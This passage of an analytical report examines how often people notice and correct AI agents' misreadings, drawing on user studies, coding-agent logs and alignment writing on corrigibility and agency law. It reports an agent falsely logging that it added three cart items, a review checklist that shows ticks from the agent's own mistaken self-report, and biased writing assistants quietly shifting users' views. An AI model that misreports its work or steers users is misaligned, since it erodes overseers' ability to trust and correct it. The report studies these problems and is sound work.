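Fell's participants answered each question before they saw what the agent had written, but people who write with an AI assistant often see its idea before they have finished forming their own. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects short essays on whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on GPT-3 suggested text whenever the writer paused. The researchers set it to favour social media for some writers and to criticise it for others.

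They interviewed 19 people right after a writing session, while replaying the session to them. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. In that experiment, 423 people wrote with a favourable assistant, 406 with a critical one and 462 without AI.

Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Those with the favourable assistant wrote more about connecting with others around the world, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The suggestions predicted the essays' topics even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

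The interviews suggest how this happened. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said that the suggestions had half convinced them that the drawbacks were greater, and that they had begun to think less about the benefits. Query theory would predict this. Some writers who disagreed with a suggestion argued against it, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about.

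Most writers felt in full control. One noticed on reflection that they had moved away from their neutral starting point but wasn't troubled, because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". In Gilbert and Ebert's studies, people who could reverse a decision grew less fond of what they had chosen. Here, being able to reverse a decision made people more willing to accept something. An "undo" button might have both effects on Ana, making her readier to accept the albums by place and, if she remembers the button, slower to prefer them.

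The topic analysis measures only what people wrote, which may not be what they believed. Jakesch and co-workers also asked writers for their views afterwards. Bhat and colleagues report that in this experiment and another, people's attitudes shifted as well as their texts, often without the writers noticing the influence. A change in attitude is closer to adoption than a change in text, but the sessions in the logs lasted about four minutes on average, and an attitude that changes so quickly may change back just as easily. Any change in the writers' views was also not a response to a misread request, because they hadn't asked for an essay with one message and received another.

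### Learning or drift?

Ana might come to prefer albums by place because using them teaches her that she remembers trips better than who was on them. That would be learning, and she would reach the same preference whichever arrangement she received first, as Plott would expect. But she might also come to prefer them only because she got them, which would be drift. In that case, she would have come to prefer albums by person just as readily if the agent had delivered those.

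The corrected choice experiments come close to isolating drift, and they show that it can happen without learning. Sharot's participants learned nothing about a holiday destination from a string of nonsense letters, and Gilbert and Ebert's students learned nothing about a poster from hearing that they couldn't exchange it, but their liking changed anyway. The effects were modest, though, and people liked the options about equally to begin with.

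Learning and drift are harder to separate in the co-writing studies. Writers were randomly assigned to assistants, and their essays moved in opposite directions depending on which one they got, so what they wrote depended partly on what they were given. But many of the suggestions made fair points. A writer who hadn't thought about misinformation and now takes it seriously has learned something, while a writer with the favourable assistant learned something different. Writers can learn from each suggestion even though the overall direction of their essays depends on which half of the case the assistant presented. They can't easily detect this because they never see the other assistant's suggestions.

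Fell didn't assign different answers at random, so we can judge his cases only by their content. The man who wanted his own smart controls seems to have learned something, because he kept his objection, narrowed it and could say what it was about. The participant who came round on the social tariff may have learned about a hardship they had overlooked, or may have wanted to agree with a kinder answer.

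Fell's agents give similar answers, so if many people move towards their agents' answers, there is reason to suspect drift. People who are learning about their own lives should often reach different answers, because their homes, families and habits differ, whereas drift would bring their answers closer together. For example, an agent can easily sort photos by place when the files contain location data. If thousands of people received albums sorted this way and came to like them, the albums' popularity might reflect what cameras record more than how people want to remember their families.

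## How often do people notice and correct an agent's mistakes?

Ana can put up with albums organized by place, or come to prefer them, only if she notices that she has them. To measure how often people notice, we need to know how many faulty results agents delivered and how many of those results people corrected. Researchers running an experiment can count both because they know which results are wrong. Logs of everyday use show the corrections but not the faults that nobody mentioned.

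### Pizza, tuna and aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser for the user and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first study, participants ran three assigned tasks at the same time and could edit the plan, take over the browser, or try again.

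| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong final results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These errors remained after participants had a chance to step in. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant read and believed this, but the cart held only two.

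The aquarium task gives a rough count of how often people notice an agent's mistakes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Participants noticed the error in three of these attempts, but none of the three participants arrived at the right answer.

The agent also made choices that the researchers didn't count as errors. It assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to supply them. The aquarium's prices also changed from day to day. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price.

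Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treated the agent's default as correct unless a participant had specified something else. This is a reasonable way to score, but it leaves out cases like Ana's, where the agent wrongly fills in a detail the request left open. For such cases, we know only that two of twelve participants noticed one assumption and three noticed another. The others may not have cared about the assumptions, since the researchers had given them the question.

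The agent's guesses about whether the user was a resident depended on how each website worked. It consistently guessed yes for a children's museum that lists all its prices on one page, and no for the aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency.

### "Probably good enough"

Three of the twelve participants noticed minor inaccuracies and let them stand. One of them asked for all the tuna appetizers and received five of the six. They noticed but said five was "probably good enough". This is tolerance, assuming they would have taken the sixth recipe if getting it took no effort.

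Another participant saw that the agent was getting aquarium prices from an unofficial website, which they said "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. This case is harder to classify because the participant noticed a problem with how the agent worked but never found out whether it affected the answer.

Seven of the twelve participants also changed their goal after seeing part or all of a result. Some added dishes to the order once they had seen the menu, and some asked for a different format. One asked instead for a table comparing several restaurants when the pizza restaurant's website caused technical trouble. The researchers then judged the result against the new goal.

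This is the most direct evidence that people using agents work out some of what they want along the way, as Slovic would expect. It is much weaker evidence of adoption, in which someone decides that a mistaken order was what they wanted. Someone who adds fries after seeing the menu has extended their request. None of these examples shows adoption, although it would be unlikely to appear in an hour-long laboratory session about ordering pizza.

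Logs are also hard to interpret because people sometimes change their goals partway through a task. If someone tells the agent "Add fries," the agent may have forgotten the fries, or the person may have only just thought of them.

### Asked outright whether a result is wrong

In the other two studies, the same researchers asked people whether finished work was correct. Participants imagined they had set the task themselves and were coming back to the result.

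The second study compared three ways of summarizing what the agent had done. Participants judged 39% of the wrong results correctly with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Together, these percentages work out to 36 correct judgements out of 69. The researchers used each display with different tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct in some cases.

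When people approved a wrong result, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could imagine following a similar process. A sensible process is poor evidence that the agent understood the request, because an agent can take sensible steps toward the wrong goal. Ana's agent read the location data, made an album for each place and filed every photograph correctly, so she would find nothing wrong if she reviewed those steps.

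For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the checklist. It marked each requirement with a tick, question mark or cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged results with this display and with a version of the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
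| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The researchers conclude that the new display helped people find errors faster without meaningfully improving their accuracy. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results shown with each display. The four-point difference in accuracy came entirely from correct results, of which people wrongly rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

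People who missed an error were more confident with the new display, though this comparison rests on 11 missed errors with each display, and the confidence interval only just excludes zero. The researchers suspect that the green ticks in the display's checklist caused the difference. They had based the checklist on the agent's own account of its work, so participants saw a tick beside a requirement even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

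The list of assumptions seems more promising for catching misreadings. Three participants disagreed with some of the assumptions and said they would have changed them if the task had been their own. Measuring accuracy couldn't capture this, because every result in the study was either right or wrong.

People who were told to look for errors, and had about five minutes for each result, caught roughly half the errors. They would probably catch fewer at home. One participant said they could "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems, and several said they wouldn't make this much effort in everyday life. But the researchers had picked tasks that nobody could check from a single screenshot, and the participants hadn't written the questions. Someone who wrote the request knows which details matter to them, and Ana can see how her albums are sorted just by opening the folder.

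### Plenty of checking, few useful checks

People can also miss a mistake after a good deal of checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants had unlimited time to reread the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

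They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the other attempts went wrong.

| Step | Attempts that got this far (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test.)

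The largest drop is between the first and second rows. Many people ran the supplied example again, or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example didn't reveal this mistake, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't have either. To find it, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance wasn't zero. In five attempts, people produced evidence of this kind but didn't realise what it meant.

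Participants were usually confident even when they missed a defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect, averaging 4.1 when they had and 3.5 when they hadn't. People who recognised a defect also spent nearly twice as long on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

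More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. The share fixed varied even more by defect, from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so a different choice of tasks could easily have made the overall rate of 39% much higher or lower.

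All of these defects broke a requirement that participants could look up, whereas a wrongly filled gap breaks no written requirement. On the other hand, participants were checking work against someone else's specification. A principal checking work against their own wishes may not need a test if the mistake is easy to see, as it is with Ana's albums. If the agent had instead left out every photograph without location data, without telling her, she would be in much the same position as the programmers.

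### Why people stop looking

Researchers studied this problem long before there were language models. Automation bias can lead people to defer to a system's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. Reliable automation also makes people monitor it less. According to Dissanayake and colleagues, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 how automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails.

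Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether seeing the agent fail would make people look more carefully. In two of each participant's six tasks, the agent's code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. These tasks can't provide a detection rate comparable to the 39%, because participants were told about the fault and couldn't submit their code until the checks passed.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. A single success may have restored their trust. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one (40% against 39%).

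Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but more of their checks were relevant, and they more often recognised what the evidence meant. Practice and suspicion probably helped too. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap". Few people expect traps when they give an agent an everyday task, such as sorting photographs, and nobody shows them afterwards which results were wrong.

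An agent that is nearly always right will misread Ana's requests less often. But if trust returns this quickly, she will also have less reason to look for misreadings, so she may notice a smaller share of them.

In a larger study of deference to AI, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that their 1,372 participants accepted an AI's faulty answers 73.2% of the time. Their questions had right answers, though, so the figure doesn't measure how often people accept something that isn't to their taste. Ana can't look up whether albums by place are correct, and she wouldn't be making a mistake if she ended up preferring them.

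### Half of all turns

Records of real use seem more encouraging. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of nearly 18,000 sessions between software developers and coding agents. The developers had installed a tool that logs these sessions and publishes them alongside their open-source code. The September 2026 version of the dataset contains over 229,000 user prompts.

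A turn is one prompt and the work the agent does in response. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after about 46% of turns and interrupted the agent during another 4.5%, about half of all turns in total. Baumann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pushback. In a correction, the user redirects the agent or supplies something it lacked, as when one developer pointed out that it had overlooked an available data field. In a rejection, the user refuses or reverses the work. In a failure report, the user says the work is broken.

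Developers also discarded much of the code that agents wrote. The versions they saved included 59.4% of it, and most of the rest was code they had decided not to keep. In the April release of the dataset, five months earlier, 44.3% survived. Agents may have improved in that time, but the dataset also grew from 205 projects to 707, and a larger share of its sessions used other companies' agents.

People seem especially ready to object to plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Baumann and colleagues similarly found that the step in which an agent finishes its plan and asks to begin made up 0.1% of all its actions but was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. A plan shows how the agent has understood the request, which a prompt to run one command usually doesn't.

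### Pushback is not a catch rate

It would be natural to conclude that developers catch most of what goes wrong. But the figure of one half is a share of turns, and the share of misreadings that people catch has a different denominator. Here are three invented sessions of ten turns each:

| | Misreadings by the agent | Misreadings the user objects to | Objections to each | Turns with pushback | Share of misreadings caught |
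|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 of 10 | 100% |
| Hurried user | 20 | 5 | 1 | 5 of 10 | 25% |
| Stubborn agent | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 of 10 | 20% |

All three users push back in half of their turns, so a researcher who sees only the pushback can't tell them apart. Nobody can calculate the last column, because nobody knows about the misreadings that drew no complaint. Sessions like the one with the stubborn agent do occur. In one from SWE-chat, an agent repeatedly changed the wrong animation setting although the user kept correcting it.

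The count also can't include a complaint about the last thing the agent delivers in a session, because Baumann and colleagues classify prompts and a session ends when the user stops writing them. The user may have stopped because the result was right, because it was good enough, or because they hadn't looked closely. If they discover a fault a week later, their complaint will appear in another session or in none.

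Some pushback is not a response to a mistake. Under the labelling instructions, corrections include changes of "requirements/direction/scope mid-task", and one example is "on second thought, skip the tests". A developer who sees a good result and thinks of something better therefore counts as pushing back. The labels are also imperfect. A small language model assigned them, and it agreed with the human labels on 79 of 100 test prompts when it only had to separate pushback from everything else.

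The dataset also omits sessions in which the developer gave up on the agent's work entirely, because that work was never saved to the project. Those sessions probably contain some of the strongest rejections. The developers are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and Baumann and colleagues most often classify them as "expert nitpickers", who have a stable goal and correct details meticulously. Someone who asks an agent to plan a holiday may be much less demanding.

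The rate of pushback also varies with the kind of work. It was highest, at 74%, in two groups of prompts, one of which involved work on user interfaces. People may object most to faults they can see, although agents may simply be worse at visual design.

Developers do accept code with faults that don't show on the screen. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer saved, a practice known as vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on each project before and after every change. Vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for code people wrote entirely themselves. The developers had accepted the vibe-coded changes, most likely without noticing the weaknesses, although scanners raise false alarms and some developers may have known about a weakness and not minded.

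Vibe coders also pushed back about as often as everyone else, but they kept more of the agent's code: 65%, compared with 56% in sessions where the person and the agent both wrote some. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean the agent's work suited the task better or that people examined it less. The percentages don't distinguish code that developers wanted from code they tolerated or never read.

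Tests with simulated users, like the shoppers in CoShop, can't fill these gaps and are weak evidence of how often real people catch a misreading. At least two recent benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, base their simulated users on SWE-chat. But a model whose instructions state the intended result doesn't get tired, skim the summary or forget what it asked for. A simulator based on transcripts can copy the complaints people made, but the transcripts don't contain the ones they would have made if they had looked.

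### What changes with experience

People might learn to supervise agents better as they use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

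Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, and it means the rise from 5% to 9% doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. A new user who refuses permission may be stopping the same error that an experienced user stops by interrupting. People who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the agent, and they may have been better at supervising it from the start.

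Users most often interrupted the agent to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), a category that would cover most misreadings. Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, 7% from users who had enough help to continue alone, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. Anthropic had Claude sort the interruptions into these groups.

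Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. That drop alone could mean that Claude made fewer errors or that staff paid less attention. Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which suggests it made fewer errors, as long as the measure of success doesn't depend on people noticing failures.

### What counts as success

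Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The researchers couldn't ask users whether they got what they wanted, so a model read each transcript and judged whether the person had succeeded. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed at least one piece of firm evidence, such as saved code that matched the work, passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user.

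The model also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task at hand. These are the results, adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software:

| | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
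| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

When a session ran into trouble, which includes errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and complaints from the user, it ended in verified success 4% of the time for novices and 15% of the time for experts.

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to give most of the benefit. This fits *Looks Fine to Me*, where better programmers fixed more silent defects but frequent users of agents didn't. Knowing the subject appears to help people catch faults more than knowing the tool does.

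However, the link between expertise and success is partly built into the ratings. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so someone who overlooks every fault will look less expert for that reason alone.

None of the evidence for a verified success shows that the person got what they intended. A developer can save code that does something slightly different from what they meant, and tests can pass, as they did with every silent defect. Complaints count as evidence that something went wrong, so a misreading counts against a session when the user notices it and has it fixed, but not when it goes unnoticed.

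Whether people explicitly confirm that an agent succeeded depends on how readily they give feedback, as well as on the results. In sessions that produced code, people in management had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupational group, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managing people may be good preparation for directing an agent, and that managers may also be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

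## What does ratification do to the claim that errors get caught?

The correctability argument relies on people to correct an agent's errors. People who adopt or tolerate a misreading don't ask for a correction, so anyone defending the argument has to decide whether such misreadings are errors, and whether it matters that nobody fixes them.

### The argument in four premises

1. An agent only has to do what its principal meant by a particular instruction. It doesn't need a consistent account of everything the principal values.
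2. A mistake in any one task costs little, and people can undo it.
3. When the agent makes a mistake, the principal notices and has it put right.
4. Corrections improve later results, so mistakes don't build up.

If all four are true, unstable preferences do little harm. Ana might give conflicting answers about albums in general, but the agent would only have to get one folder right, and she would tell it if it got that wrong.

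Seth Herd and the AI researcher Paul Christiano each defend a view close to parts of this claim. Both write mainly about keeping very capable AI systems under human control, and neither claims that people reliably notice when an AI agent has misread their request.

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps people correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control. He argues that such an AI needs to be only roughly right at first about what people want. Even a rough picture of their preferences is enough to work out that they would like the picture improved, so the AI will help to improve it. He therefore expects a "broad basin of attraction" in which probable errors "will be gracefully corrected". This supports the fourth premise, but the errors he describes are flaws in the AI and its picture of people's preferences, and the AI does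 much of the correcting.

Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges can meet that definition, and so can Ana's agent. An aligned AI can therefore still misread a request, and somebody has to catch the mistake.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* makes the second premise precise. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the average over a long period matters. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of ρ*k*√*T*, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, *k* is the number of decisions before developers can retrain the system on the results, and *T* is the total number of decisions. If ρ and *k* are both 1, and ignoring the constant, that allows a loss of 100 over 10,000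 decisions and 1,000 over a million, so the loss per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

The reasoning depends on a good objective, one that scores each decision by how good it really was. Christiano sets up the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding such an objective, and doesn't claim that the world is low-stakes. Anyone who cites low stakes as a reason not to worry about what people want assumes that problem is already solved.

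Herd comes closer to the first and third premises. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* takes a good employee as its model. The first time this employee is asked for a report, they repeat back what they will prepare, where they will get the information and when it will be ready. Even if they are certain that the boss badly wants a vacation, they don't arrange a month's cover without asking. Much of the error-catching therefore happens before the work begins. Herd also requires that the system improve slowly and that the person in charge be "really diligent in asking questions". The later *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* credits the approach with only "some corrigibility" and lists its dependence on unreliable humans among the problems.

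*Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) disputes the first premise. It argues that every instruction is ambiguous, so the AI must either use its own judgement or ask, and the answer will contain new ambiguities. The AI eventually has to stop asking and act. It also argues that, because people have conflicting wishes, the AI would end up either working out what they would want on full reflection or resolving some conflict the wrong way. In a reply, Herd agrees that long-term intent is mostly incoherent, but limits the claim to one person's short-term intent, which means following instructions as that person intended them.

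The reply works for Ana's "by person", because she meant something definite when she asked. It doesn't help with the group portrait of nine relatives, because she hadn't decided anything about it. The first premise holds wherever the principal had already decided what they wanted, and a misreading can only occur in those cases.

### Four steps between a misreading and a repair

"Catching" an error can mean noticing a departure from the request, judging it wrong, asking for a change, or getting a result without the fault. Suppose agents misread 100 requests. Principals don't notice 40 of the departures, adopt 20, tolerate 10 and challenge 30. The agents repair 27 of the 30 that principals challenge.

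| Step | Misreadings that get this far | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the request | 100 | |
| The principal notices the departure | 60 | 60% |
| The principal judges it wrong | 40 | 67% |
| The principal asks for a change | 30 | 75% |
| The repair works | 27 | 90% |

A developer's records contain only the last two rows, 30 complaints and 27 repairs. The developer can therefore truthfully report that the agents resolved 90% of complaints, although they fixed only 27% of all misreadings. These numbers are invented, but a similar gap appears whenever many misreadings never lead to a complaint and agents repair most of those that do.

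The records also mislead the developer about what to improve. Perfect repairs would raise the total only from 27 to 30, but if principals noticed 90 departures instead of 60 and the other shares stayed the same, the total would rise to about 40.

Even the 90% could be too high. A complaint usually counts as resolved when the principal stops complaining, and a principal who overlooks faults in first results may overlook them in repairs. Ana could ask for albums by person, see her grandmother's name on one, and close the window without noticing that half its pictures show a great-aunt.

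### Were the twenty adopted results errors?

In 20 of the 73 misreadings that agents didn't correct, the principal ended up preferring what they got. Whether these count as errors depends on the standard used.

| Standard: a result is an error if it departs from ... | Errors | Put right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| what the principal meant when asking | 100 | 27 | 27% |
| what the principal prefers on seeing the result | 80 | 27 | 34% |
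| what the principal would prefer with full information and no influence | 79 | 24 | 30% |

The last row needs three further assumptions. Suppose that 10 of the 20 adopted results suit the principal better, while the other 10 principals have only got used to theirs. Suppose also that 8 of the 40 unnoticed results would be improvements if the principal knew everything relevant, and that 3 of the 27 repairs replaced something better. That leaves 79 errors and 24 useful repairs.

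**What the principal meant** is the right standard for judging whether the agent understood, and it fits Herd's phrase about following instructions as the person intended them. It is too strict as a measure of harm because it still counts wishes that people have dropped. If Ana now prefers albums by place because she remembers trips better than faces, having the agent redo them would make her worse off.

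Judging the agent by **what the principal prefers on seeing the result** respects her judgement, and defenders of the correctability argument can fairly ask for this standard. But the result may have helped form that preference. Christiano considers an AI that represents people's preferences by how they would answer "how happy would you be if I did *a*?", and thinks it could easily predict that they would object to an action chosen to manipulate them. Ana's agent did not plan to change her taste, so a check for manipulation would find nothing, even if her taste then changed.

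This standard also leaves it unclear whether the 40 unnoticed results are errors, because those principals never saw the feature. If they had looked and adopted at the same rate as the others (20 of 60), about 13 more results would cease to be errors, and the share of errors put right would rise to 40%. If all 40 would have been happy with the result, the share would be 27 of 40, or 68%. To reach 90%, a defender would also have to stop counting the tolerated results as errors, although those principals still prefer what they meant.

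The standard of **full information and no influence** separates learning from drift, which the other two standards can't do. But nobody can observe it directly, because Ana would have to live with both arrangements without either shaping her taste, and full information might itself change what she cares about.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models people whose preferences change over time and may respond to what the AI does. It compares eight definitions of alignment for such people. Each definition either tended to allow unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious. This suggests there may be no simple replacement for "what the person wants" once the AI affects it.

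In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging AI systems by norms that suit their social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. For Ana, the question would be whether a good assistant would have asked before sorting 4,000 pictures, or at least mentioned its guess, and the answer doesn't change if she later grows fond of the albums.

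### What agency law requires before consent counts

The law of agency already has norms of this kind for human agents. Courts sometimes have to decide whether a person who never authorized an act has become bound by going along with it afterwards. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called restatements. Its *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes the definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start.

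Ratification generally doesn't bind a person who didn't know the material facts, under section 4.06 of the institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency. Deborah DeMott, the restatement's lead drafter, explains in *Ratification* that the principal must be informed of all of those facts and must consent to specific conduct. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, similarly requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

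DeMott illustrates the rule with a case from Colorado. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for clients, and the insurer argued that by keeping this money he had ratified the settlement. The court held that his actions didn't clearly amount to ratification, because nothing he signed to get the payment mentioned approving the settlement.

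By this test, none of the 40 unnoticed results would count as ratified. The 20 adopted results would count only if the principals knew the facts that mattered. For example, Ana can see that her albums are sorted by place without knowing that the agent left out 300 pictures with no location data, or that sorting them again would take two minutes.

American law has a parallel for the ten tolerated results too. Ratifying only to avoid a loss doesn't release the agent from responsibility. If an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal can claim the money in the bankruptcy and still hold the agent responsible. Ana can likewise keep the albums because she doesn't want to spend her evening on another round, without agreeing that the agent did what she asked. A developer who followed these rules would credit the agent with at most 20 of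 the 70 accepted results.

Legal systems differ on what silence means. DeMott reports that South African courts infer ratification from conduct only if the conduct has no other reasonable reading. In Germany, the other party to a contract can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence then count as a refusal. Belgian law treats a long silence as implied consent. A developer who counts every session without a complaint as a success goes further than the Belgian rule, since the user may not know there is anything to object to.

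The comparison has limits. These rules mostly settle what people owe to third parties, and nobody else has a claim on Ana's folder. Also, under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act that way. If albums by place were a reasonable reading of "so that I can find things", a human assistant would have had authority, and Ana would have nothing to ratify. An agent would pass this test in many cases where it filled a gap in its instructions wrongly.

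A more useful rule in the excerpts is that a principal's consent excuses disloyal conduct only if the agent has disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, unless the principal already knows them or doesn't want to know them. The rule concerns disloyalty, and a misreading is usually an honest mistake. But an agent that mentions its guess and offers the alternative gives Ana the information she needs to consent. Her silence would then be better evidence, provided she read the message.

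### Do the uncaught errors cost much?

A defender of the correctability argument can accept that agents correct only 27% of misreadings and still claim that the other 73% do little harm.

That is often true of adopted results. If Ana now values albums by place above the 100 she put on albums by person, she has lost nothing by her own present judgement, and may have gained. The loss from tolerated results is at most the effort of changing them plus the advantage they get from already being in place, which came to 22 in the earlier example. If re-sorting is easy, she can't lose much by leaving the albums as they are. If a report would take weeks to redo, the possible loss is much larger.

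The loss from the 40 unnoticed results has no such ceiling, because nobody compared it with anything. Ana might lose 5 or 90. The claim that people lose little from a result they like therefore covers 20 of the 73 results, and the 10 tolerated ones to the extent that changing them would have been easy, but it doesn't cover the unnoticed ones, which are the largest group.

For that group, a defender can argue that serious errors are easy to notice. Suppose 90 of the 100 misreadings do their principals 1 unit of harm each and the other 10 do 20 units each, for a total of 290.

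| | Grave errors repaired | Minor errors repaired | Cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave errors are easy to see | 8 of 10 | 19 of 90 | 179 of 290 (62%) |
| Grave errors are hard to see | 1 of 10 | 26 of 90 | 46 of 290 (16%) |

Both rows contain 27 repairs. If more serious errors are easier to notice, people remove most of the harm by fixing about a quarter of the errors, and the third premise could be wrong about the number of errors caught but right about the harm removed. The available evidence weakly suggests the opposite, since heavy users of agents expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. Serious misreadings could be easy or hard to notice. Anyone would see that a report covers the wrong country, but a report that omits unpublished studies without a note may be just as misleading and still look complete.

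Tests and other people catch some errors that principals miss, although a test of the written requirements won't reveal that the agent filled a gap wrongly. A second AI system that reviews the result against the request will probably find albums by place acceptable for the same reason the first one did. Other people can help when they know the principal or have to use the result. Ana's cousin might ask why there is no album of their grandmother. But he might also complain about something Ana intended, since he is judging the albums by his own wishes. If other people exposed 10 of the 40 unnoticed misreadings and agents repaired them all, the total would rise from 27 to 37.

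Herd's good employee suggests a better defence: checking the interpretation before doing the work. Ana can reject a proposal with one word, before there are albums for her to get attached to, and Claude Code users readily reject plans, which suggests that many people would do the same. Checking first would prevent many misreadings that people would otherwise have to catch. But agents seldom asked in the experiments on incomplete requests, and Ana can't confirm a plan in much detail if she hasn't yet formed a view.

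### What an accepted error does next

So far, this report has treated each misreading as a single event with its own harm. The fourth premise concerns later results, which accepted misreadings can affect in at least three ways.

**Accepted errors can become the new baseline.** Suppose Ana's albums by place are worth 15 less to her than the ones she meant. That is below her threshold of 22, so she keeps them. A year later she asks the agent to sort the new pictures "the same way", and it merges the smaller places into countries, which makes the result worth another 15 less to her. She compares it with last year's albums, so the loss is again below 22 and she keeps it. The total loss from what she first meant is now 30, which she would have objected to at the start. The losses build up only if she judges each result against the previous one, so clearly remembering or writing down what she originally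 wanted would protect her.

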